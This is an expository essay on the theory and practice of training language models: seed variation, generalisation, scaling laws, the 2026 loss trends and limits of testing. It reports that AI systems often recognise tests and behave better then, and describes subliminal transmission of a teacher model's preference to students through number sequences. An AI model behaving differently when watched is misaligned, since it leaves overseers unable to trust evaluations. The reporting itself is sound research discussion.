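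Networks look more alike when researchers compare how each one relates inputs to one another. A common method takes a set of inputs, finds each one's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many they share. Other methods compare all the distances between inputs at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores from these other methods tend to rise with a network's size even if nothing is shared. Wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which researchers pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which image went with which caption, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured across all distances,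 but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours.

Both results can be true. For example, three items might lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3 in one network and at 0, 1 and 30 in another. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but some of the distances are very different. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across models. The models agreed increasingly on which items were related, including when the links between items joined the whole set, but the agreement weakened when the distances had to match as well.

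The number of inputs also matters. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the trend towards shared neighbours became much weaker when the test set grew from 1,024 items to a million. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that this is at least partly because the ten nearest items in a larger set are much closer together, so the models must agree on finer details. They also found that about 88 percent of the shared links in You's wider network joined an item to its nearest neighbour. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, they still found some of the overall convergence that Gröger and colleagues' correction had removed. Whether models converge overall is still an open question, and a claim that two models "learn the same representation" means little without a stated measure.

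Most of this debate is about comparing image models with language models, which is harder than comparing two runs of one recipe with different random seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four runs of a small model with different seeds and found the same large-scale internal structure in all of them, along with smaller differences that nobody has explained.

Some differences between seeds show up only in unusual experiments. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When both began as the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students favoured the animal more than any comparison model did, and among those students the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student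 came from runs with the same starting weights but a different data order, the figures were 47 percent and 6.0 points. When the starting weights differed too, they were 19 percent and 0.8 points. The sequences evidently affected a student more when its weights had the same history as the teacher's. In OLMo models, another open family, a shared history made less difference.

### What another run would share

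The two-weight example explains much of this evidence. Different seeds tend to produce the same result when a great many training examples bear on it. This is true of the loss, average scores, the stage at which basic abilities appear, the probabilities of common words and at least the rough relations between inputs. The result can depend on the seed when few examples bear on it or when the examples fit several rules, as with answers to particular questions, predictions of rare words and the rule a model applies to an unfamiliar sentence. The individual weights can also depend on the seed, but this is because many sets of weights can produce nearly the same behaviour.

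Chance can also make a training run fail, and the recipe affects how likely that is. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs on deliberately corrupted data that differed only in their seed. In two of them the loss rose and stayed high, while the other two stayed stable. With clean data, no run failed across 20 seeds.

For the largest models, nobody outside the companies can check which behaviours are accidental, and the companies may not know either, because repeating a training run of that size would be enormously expensive. The biggest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention has ten models with 7 billion parameters each, and its checkpoints are not public. A developer can test the model it has, but if that model gives a harmful answer, the developer can't tell from a single run whether the recipe made the answer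 likely or the seed happened to produce it.

The same problem affects claims that a change to the recipe improved a model. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that, at 1.3 billion parameters, the random starting weights or data order can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent, which is as large as many reported improvements. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial data helps a 3-billion-parameter model. The estimated effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9 across three random seeds. A team that ran only one seed might have reported that the method did harm.

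## How much of training does theory explain?

A good enough theory of training would let researchers calculate the likely results from the recipe, without repeated runs. They can already do this for some simplified networks and for a few measurable properties of real ones. Much of the modern work goes back to an experiment that seemed to contradict the theory of the time.

### Networks that can memorise noise

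A model generalises if it does well on examples it has not seen. According to the classical account, it will do so if it fits its training data and comes from a class of models too simple to fit arbitrary data. A straight line that passes close to a hundred points has probably captured a real trend, because no line could pass close to a hundred arbitrary points. A curve flexible enough to pass through any hundred points would fit these with or without a trend, so its fit is not evidence of one.

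In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. With no change of settings, the networks still learned to reproduce all the training labels. The random labels had no relation to the photographs, so on new photographs the networks were wrong 90 percent of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes. The networks did generalise when trained on the true labels, although the classical account gave no reason to expect this of networks that could memorise random labels.

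Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as shrinking every weight slightly at each step, was an obvious possible explanation for why networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues found that it could help but was neither necessary nor sufficient. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well".

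Two other surprises are double descent and grokking. In double descent, as a model gains parameters, its error on new data falls, rises as it begins to fit noise, and then falls again once the model is big enough to fit the training data perfectly. Textbooks taught only the first fall and the rise. In grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, a small network fits its training examples early in training, does badly on new ones for a long while, and then suddenly does well. A developer who stopped training as soon as the network fit its examples would think it had only memorised them.

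### Is generalisation still a mystery?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He traces double descent back to 1989 work by Opper and colleagues, and says that researchers do not usually regard grokking as a problem for existing theory. His main idea is the soft inductive bias, which favors some solutions without ruling out others.

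Wilson's example is a polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of x up to the 150th. Its loss penalizes each coefficient, more heavily for higher powers. This model can pass through any set of points, including pure noise. Given points on a straight line, however, it fits the line, because using higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The polynomial therefore behaves as Zhang's networks did, though it isn't a neural network. Wilson also reproduced Zhang's results on partly corrupted labels with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method.

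He argues that long-standing mathematics covers such cases too. One theorem says that, for a model's error rate,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and P is the weight that someone assigned to this particular model before seeing the data. If P shrinks by half with each extra bit needed to describe the model, ln(1/P) is roughly 0.69 times the size in bits of the compressed model. It makes no difference how many other models training could have reached.

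CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If a network trained on them compresses to 1,000 bits, the formula limits its error on new images to about 8 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised random labels must store about 3.3 bits per image, or 166,000 bits in total. The limit is then more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Real networks need far more than 1,000 bits, but the bounds can still be informative. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues that puts the error of a CIFAR-10 model with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent probability.

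This seems to refute the claim that flexible networks contradict mathematics when they generalise well. The organisers of a March 2026 workshop at Oberwolfach, a German mathematics institute, still wrote in *Modern and Emerging Phenomena in Machine Learning* (2026) that classical theories do not adequately explain what modern systems do. Part of the disagreement is about which theories are classical. Some of the best-known ones are based on how well a whole class of models can fit random labels, and Zhang's experiment shows that those are useless here. Wilson's bound is also textbook material, but it applies to the specific model that training found.

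For the same reason, the bound is of limited help in understanding training. To use it, a researcher must first train the model, compress it and measure its training error. The result shows that a compressible solution generalises, but doesn't explain why training found one. Wilson suggests that simple solutions may take up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. He cites Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew sets of weights at random until one had a low loss, and found that such networks could generalise about as well as trained ones. If that holds widely, the architecture, rather than gradient descent, accounts for much of the generalisation. But Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased towards simple solutions, and he does not claim that deep learning is fully understood.

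The guarantee also covers only average error on examples like those in the training data. Two different question-forming rules fit the training data of Zhao's small language models. A bound of this kind would hold for either rule, so we couldn't use it to tell which one a model had learned.

The original puzzle is less acute for large language models because, as Wilson notes, many of them do not have more parameters than data. The largest K2 model saw about 40 tokens of pretraining text per parameter. Which regularities such a model learns, and when, is still a puzzle.

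### Networks simple enough to solve

For some simplified networks, researchers can calculate the whole course of training. One is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. Its smallest version is y = w₂w₁x, where a single weight could replace the product w₂w₁.

Suppose the data contain a strong pattern, which requires the product w₂w₁ to reach 4, and a weak one, which requires a separate pair of weights to reach a product of 1. All four weights start at 0.1, x is 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. The strong pattern's product gets halfway to its target in about 75 steps, and the weak one's in about 230. After 150 steps, the network has learned the strong pattern almost completely but the weak one only about a sixth of the way. The weak pattern lags because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so both weights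 change slowly while they are small. A stronger pattern makes them grow faster, which shortens this slow start. With one weight per pattern, starting at zero, both patterns would be halfway after 69 steps.

According to Simon and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a full deep linear network can split into independent problems of this sort, given suitable inputs and starting weights. Such a network learns the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. If the strong patterns are mostly real and the weak ones mostly noise, this order could help a network generalise. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the language models they studied matched how common each word was before they used context, which is consistent with learning simpler functions first.

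But a deep linear network leaves out a great deal. However many layers it has, the trained network just adds up its inputs in fixed proportions, so it cannot learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on.

The other main simplification keeps the nonlinear steps but assumes that the weights hardly move from their starting values, so the output changes in proportion to the changes in the weights. A number called the neural tangent kernel then determines how much a training step on one input alters the output for another. It is calculated by multiplying the two outputs' sensitivities to each weight and adding up the products over all the weights.

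In the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the sensitivities are the inputs, so the kernel between (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. When the network trains on (1, 1) with an error of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, its output for (1, 0) should rise by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. It did so from both earlier starting points, going from 0 to 1 in one case and from 2 to 3 in the other. The kernel explains the rise of 1, but the final outputs still differ by 2 because the starting weights were different.

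The kernel of that small network never changes, but in most networks it changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues found in 2018 that it stays fixed if the layers are infinitely wide and the starting weights follow a common rule. Each weight then barely changes, but together the changes alter the output a lot. For such networks, theorists can solve the training exactly and accurately predict the average error on new data. Double descent appears in these calculations too.

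Researchers call this regime "lazy" because the representations inside the network barely change during training. Real networks learn new representations, and the theory of lazy training tends to overestimate how much data they need. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019), a network of 200 units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. Theorists call this second kind of training "rich".

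Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy, though pretraining presumably is not, since it starts from random weights. Theorists have solved a few special cases that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a unified framework for them.

### The edge of stability

In *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen (2026) argues that plain gradient descent is the simplest optimisation algorithm that researchers do not yet understand in deep learning. The reason involves curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes.

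Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along one direction is approximately ½cx², where x is the distance from the bottom and c is the curvature. The gradient is cx, so each step multiplies x by (1 − learning rate × c). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but halves the distance. At a curvature of 20 the factor is −1, and the weight jumps from side to side forever, as the weight in y = wx did with a learning rate of 2. At 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance has grown more than a hundredfold. In general, training becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate.

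A large network has a huge number of directions, and the limit applies to the curvature in the steepest-sided one, called the network's sharpness. In 2021 Cohen and others reported that sharpness usually does not stay below the limit during training, contrary to the traditional explanation of why training works. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run, in which an image classifier was trained with a learning rate of 0.01, making the limit 200. Its sharpness rose past 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, each swing wider than the last, and the loss went up. By the calculation above, the swings should have kept growing. Instead the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings shrank. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while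 the loss fell unevenly.

In 2023, Damian and colleagues explained why the swings stop growing. The simple calculation treats curvature as fixed, but in a network it changes with the weights. In the simplest example, the loss is ½cx², and both x and the curvature c are weights. The gradient with respect to c is ½x², so every step lowers c by the learning rate times ½x². Suppose x starts at 1, c starts at 21, and the learning rate is 0.1. The swings in x grow from 1 to about 1.8, and c falls faster as they widen. After ten steps c is below 20, and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, something pushes the sharpness up again, so the process repeats. Cohen and colleagues have no explanation for that upward push.

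Usually a network reaches the limit in several directions at once, and its exact path becomes complicated and often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore calculated the average path. When they averaged over many swings, the movement back and forth cancelled out, but the lowering of the sharpness did not, because it depends on x², which is never negative. With one direction at the limit, the average path follows

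rate of change of the weights = −learning rate × (gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of the sharpness)

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness exactly at its limit, so the researchers could calculate it instead of fitting it to the results.

They compared these calculations with actual training in six kinds of small network, including a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The predicted weights generally stayed close to the averaged real ones, and the network's outputs matched too. The loss falls steadily along the average path, even while the measured loss goes up and down. They also analysed RMSProp, a relative of AdamW, and found that its oscillations steer it towards flatter regions where it can take bigger steps. Progress was slower when they removed this effect from the calculation.

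These predictions are unusually accurate, but their derivation is informal and the test conditions were very different from those of a commercial training run. Every step used the whole dataset, whereas each pretraining step of the largest K2 model used only a batch of its data. The predictions were less accurate at high learning rates and with cross-entropy, the kind of loss that language models use. Only small networks were practical to test, because calculating the average path takes so much computation. Still, the work shows that training can have a predictable average path even when its exact path is too complicated to analyse.

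### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues, including Cohen, see such results as the beginnings of a theory they call "learning mechanics". It would describe how gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. They want the theory to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They also cite as evidence scaling laws, methods for transferring settings from small models to large ones, and similarities between the representations of different networks.

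They compare their aim to the study of fluids. Nobody can calculate the full path of turbulent water in a pipe, but the pipe's diameter and the water's speed, density and viscosity combine into a single number that predicts whether the flow will be turbulent. A similar theory of training could be useful even if it didn't describe how any single weight changes.

Simon and colleagues describe work with large models as still "more alchemy than science" and list ten open problems, which they expect theorists to solve within a decade. No theory can reliably predict from the data how quickly loss will fall as a model grows. Theorists do not yet know in what precise sense networks prefer simple functions, or how to define mathematically a "feature" that a network has learned. They also cannot fully explain why learning rules such as Adam and Muon train language models better than simpler ones. *Is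 numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, a 2026 tutorial at ICML, a large machine learning conference, similarly concludes that simple ideas explain many of the choices that engineers make, but that some important ones remain unexplained.

Sceptics point out that decades of work have not produced a theory, but Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that other sciences also took decades. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. Some sceptics think AI will understand itself before people understand it, but Simon and colleagues think human scientists are more likely to make the breakthroughs, with AI's help. That forecast is the weakest part of their case, but they also argue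 that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow, even if an AI system discovers it.

In *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer found the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. According to the reviewer, the field has mostly explained things experimenters already knew. The main exception is a set of rules for adjusting settings as models grow, and simpler reasoning can produce those too. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models. The reviewer later became slightly more positive about the work on very wide networks.

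One commenter on the review argued that the failure of such sophisticated theory to extend to the largest models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. The reviewer pointed out that Zhang's experiment had already shown that the data matter, because changing only the labels, with the same networks and settings, eliminated generalisation. No account of gradient descent alone could explain that difference. Simon and colleagues agree that theorists need a theory of data as well as one of learning, and nobody has a good theory of language data.

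### Is training opaque in principle?

Some philosophers doubt that more work will close all these gaps. *The Opacity of Descent*, a paper on ICML's 2026 programme, argues that researchers can design architectures and losses by intuition but cannot predict what kind of solution training will find. It calls optimisation "structurally resistant to predictive intuition" and says that only after training do researchers understand the features a network has learned. This is compatible with *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), which calls the training procedure itself transparent because students in a first course often program it themselves.

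In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) accept that developers have complete access to training. But they argue that training shares three of the properties that make complex natural systems, such as populations of predators and prey, hard to understand.

- It is sensitive to the starting weights. In one study they cite, changing only the range of the random starting values altered the test error by up to 12 percent.
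- It involves feedback, since each weight's update depends on all the other weights and then affects their later updates.
- It is sensitive to the data. Koh and Liang (2017) changed one training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the trained model reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing the properties that cause it would change how networks learn. They allow that reducing opacity might be a "pipe dream" unless algorithms are built to be interpretable from the outset.

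Stein and Raidl's argument is persuasive about the detailed path of training, but much weaker about its averages. At the edge of stability, feedback makes the weights swing unpredictably, but it also holds the sharpness near 2 divided by the learning rate. Stein and Raidl observe something similar in ecology, where equations can describe populations of predators and prey although nobody can track every hunt. They themselves recommend looking for the right level of coarse description, which is close to what Simon and colleagues propose.

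The evidence about starting weights also supports more than one conclusion, because training can be sensitive to a setting that theory helps explain. Stein and Raidl say that choosing these weights is often guesswork, but theorists can derive how large they should be for a given network width so that signals neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the layers. The same kind of analysis distinguishes lazy from rich training.

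Koh and Liang's image is harder to dismiss, since a tiny change in the data altered particular predictions. But they found the change by calculation, so someone with the right method could foresee its effect, even though someone looking at the picture could not. The case shows that intuition is limited, which is the main claim of *The Opacity of Descent*, but not that prediction is impossible. The paper's own remedy is to set up networks in ways based on how they learn features, which suggests that theory can provide some foresight.

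### Averages and single answers

Nearly all the successful predictions are of averages over many weights, examples or steps. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong fee because its model gives the correct token a probability of 1 percent instead of 50. This raises the loss on that token from 0.69 to 4.61, but it raises the average loss over one K2 training batch of 33.5 million tokens by only about 0.0000001. A theory could therefore predict the average loss correctly to six decimal places and still not distinguish a model that makes this mistake from one that does not.

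Learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself, as Simon and colleagues concede, so more precise predictions would not be enough. They invite readers to try writing a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats from an image's pixel values. People train networks for such tasks because they cannot write the formula. Predicting how fast a network will learn to recognise dogs would not reveal which features of a picture it uses to do so.

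## How can engineers build what they cannot explain?

Engineers can plan a large training run without knowing how the finished network will recognise a dog. They do need to estimate how good the model is likely to be and choose its settings beforehand, because few companies can afford to train their largest model twice. So they train many small models, measure how the loss changes with model size and the amount of training data, and fit a formula to the measurements. They use the formula to plan the large run, then test the finished model.

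OpenAI was able to forecast GPT-4's final loss without knowing what any of the model's weights did. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company made the forecast shortly after training began, using results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The forecast was accurate for the model's loss on OpenAI's own code, which GPT-4 had not seen in training.

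### A formula for the loss

The usual formula, known as a scaling law, is

loss = floor + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to smaller runs. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since some text is unpredictable (nobody can guess a stranger's phone number from the words before it). The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss.

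In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted a floor of 1.69, with A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Putting two of DeepMind's models into the formula gives the following.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

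By this formula, Gopher was much too big for its data. To check, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with a similar amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data (N × D). Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests.

The fitted numbers are less certain than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they read off a graph in the paper, and got a floor of 1.82. Their version predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, nearly the same as the original fit, but gives a different estimate of how much of that loss any model could remove. A formula like this can be reliable near the training runs it was fitted to and still predict poorly far beyond them.

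Developers often want to know how much a model would improve with more computation. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss was proportional to computation raised to a power of about −0.05. If the reducible loss follows that rule, ten times the computation multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Starting from a reducible loss of 1, three tenfold increases would bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. Each increase takes ten times as much computation as the last and reduces the loss by a little less. Halving the reducible loss would take 2²⁰ times the computation, or about a million times.

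No one knows why the exponent is 0.05 rather than 0.5. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, including the number of dimensions along which the data vary and the mixture of common and rare skills in the data, but the architecture and the learning rule may also matter. Since no theory reliably predicts the exponents, engineers have to measure them, and remeasure them when they substantially change the training recipe.

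### Settings that carry over

The formula assumes that each model trains with good settings, but the best learning rate for a small network is often badly wrong for a large one. This is one problem that theory has helped with.

Suppose a unit in a network adds up the values of 1,000 other units, each multiplied by a weight, and each value is about 1. Learning rules such as AdamW move every weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small its gradient. If the learning rate is 0.001 and all the changes push the sum in the same direction, one step changes it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. In a network ten times as wide, a step with the same learning rate changes the sum by 10, which could easily wreck training. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the change back to 1.

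The random starting weights need a different correction. Because they have no common direction, their contributions partly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of the width. In a network ten times as wide, they should therefore be smaller by a factor of about 3.2.

The maximal update parameterisation, published by Yang and Hu in 2021, is a set of such rules for every layer. It lets each layer change as much as possible while keeping the outputs from growing without limit as the network gets wider, and it keeps very wide networks out of the "lazy" regime, in which they learn no new representations. Under these rules the best learning rate for a narrow network is close to the best for a wide one, so a team can search for it on the narrow network, which takes less compute. In 2022 Yang, Hu and others tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one of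 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published scores of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining.

The arithmetic above gives some support to the LessWrong reviewer's remark that simpler reasoning can produce such rules. Still, engineers trained networks for decades without them, and the rules came from the study of infinitely wide networks. The theory gives only the ratio between the two networks' learning rates, so someone still has to find the first rate by trial. Depth is also harder to handle than width. Simon and colleagues describe two reasonable ways to scale down each layer as a network gets deeper. These lead to qualitatively different solutions, and it is not clear which one theorists should study.

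### The break in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which he called a "much simpler and less interpretable process".

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's code that the company had held out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These declines raise the typical probability of the correct token by about 2 percent and 17 percent a year, respectively. Extending the earlier trend from February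 to November gives a drop of less than 0.02, while the new trend gives almost 0.12. The size of the change depends on how one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

A trend that had lasted three years was therefore a bad guide to the fourth. But this isn't quite a failure of the scaling law, which relates loss to parameters and data, not dates. The law could have held throughout if OpenAI suddenly used far more computation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for something close to this, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The law does rule out the same recipe improving faster while computation grows at a steady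 rate, because each tenfold increase in computation removes less loss than the one before. Something in the inputs or the methods must have changed. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning writer Raschka (2026) said he would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, and that would do a lot to settle the matter.

There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI acknowledges the set of held-out code is small, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but he also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change can alter the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well.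 If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 and the word is one token, the loss is 1.39. If the word is two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its total probability is still 1/4, but the loss per token is 0.69. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so the two companies' raw figures are not directly comparable.

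Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with his own company's curve in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and part of the difference may come from how flat OpenAI's curve had been before. This fits gw's account fairly well.

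### What a lower loss buys

Even a correct forecast of the loss leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss, though they came almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 could do far more because OpenAI had since improved its post-training and moved to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss.

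The two measures also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an index that combines scores on many tests. The best score on it began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing. When the loss began to change faster in 2026, METR found no matching change of pace in Epoch AI's index or in its own. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model could score higher on the tests by making better use of a long answer, even if its loss stayed the same.

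In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with public weights and measured the loss of each one's pretrained base in a way that did not depend on its tokenizer. He then used a linear fit to predict Epoch AI's index from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. The uncertainty in that share is wide (35 to 75 percent), and he isn't sure the result holds for closed models.

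### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

Pretraining also adds to the difficulty, because it can produce abilities that engineers cannot predict from the loss curve. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including some in arithmetic, on which small language models scored about as well as guessing while models above a certain size did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so no one could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

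Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right 0.1 percent of the time. That rises to 11 percent at 0.8 per token, 35 percent at 0.9 and 60 percent at 0.95. Steady improvement on individual tokens therefore looks like a sudden jump in the share of correct answers. When they gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

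This explains the shape of the curves well, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who asks for a sum wants all the digits right, so the abrupt score is often the one that matters. To forecast that score, an engineer needs the probabilities for that particular task, which the average loss does not provide. Du and colleagues also found in 2024 that on some tests, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring.

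Schaeffer and others later described a complication with multiple-choice tests, where a model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.10 to 0.20 but raises that of a wrong option from 0.08 to 0.25. Its loss on the right answer drops from 2.30 to 1.61, but it now picks the wrong answer.

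GPT-4's performance was predictable on some tasks but not on others. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict accurately how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But on another task, judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly everything right.

By 2025 researchers had moved on somewhat from asking whether emergence is real. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published data that year and found that scores on particular tasks followed a simple scaling trend in only 39 percent of cases, and that small changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Zhao and colleagues ran experiments with many random seeds and found that a jump can be partly due to chance, because near the critical size some runs acquire an ability and others don't. So how tasks are scored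 explains many jumps, though probably not all, and no one can reliably use a forecast of loss to predict what a model will be able to do.

In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, the loss a model would have if it gave every correct token a probability of one half. He admits that he does not know what those capabilities will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

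### Testing instead of explaining

Developers make up for the missing explanation by testing the finished model. Most people come to trust a drug or a bridge bearing the same way, and it works well for common situations that resemble the tests.

Rare failures are much harder to test for. If 3,000 test conversations contain no harmful answer, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could still give nearly 10,000 harmful answers daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million conversations without a harmful answer, and they would have to be typical of what users will ask. But people trying to make the model misbehave don't ask typical questions or choose them at random.

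A second difficulty, peculiar to this technology, is that AI systems can usually tell when they are being tested and behave better then, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A bridge bearing carries its load in the same way whether or not an inspector is present. METR was considering very realistic simulations as a remedy but did not know whether they would be feasible. It was also running out of long tasks for measuring ability, because the best models could already do almost all of them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. Pachocki expects auditing methods to get worse and models' awareness of tests to increase as the loss falls further.

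Testing is still useful, and a developer who skipped it would have very little else to rely on. But testing justifies trust in a system its developers can't explain only to the extent that the tests resemble how the system will be used.

### Alchemy and steam engines

Researchers have argued for years about whether this way of working is respectable. At the field's largest conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for a ten-year-old paper and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He credited alchemists with real achievements in metallurgy, dyes and glass, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He complained that researchers relied on tricks they couldn't explain, and described a team whose training had collapsed after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. He thought alchemy was fine for sharing photographs,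 but not for systems that affect health care and public debate.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering has almost always come before the theory that explains it, as the telescope came before much of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also warned that a demand for theory had done harm once before, when researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks lacked theoretical guarantees, despite evidence that they worked.

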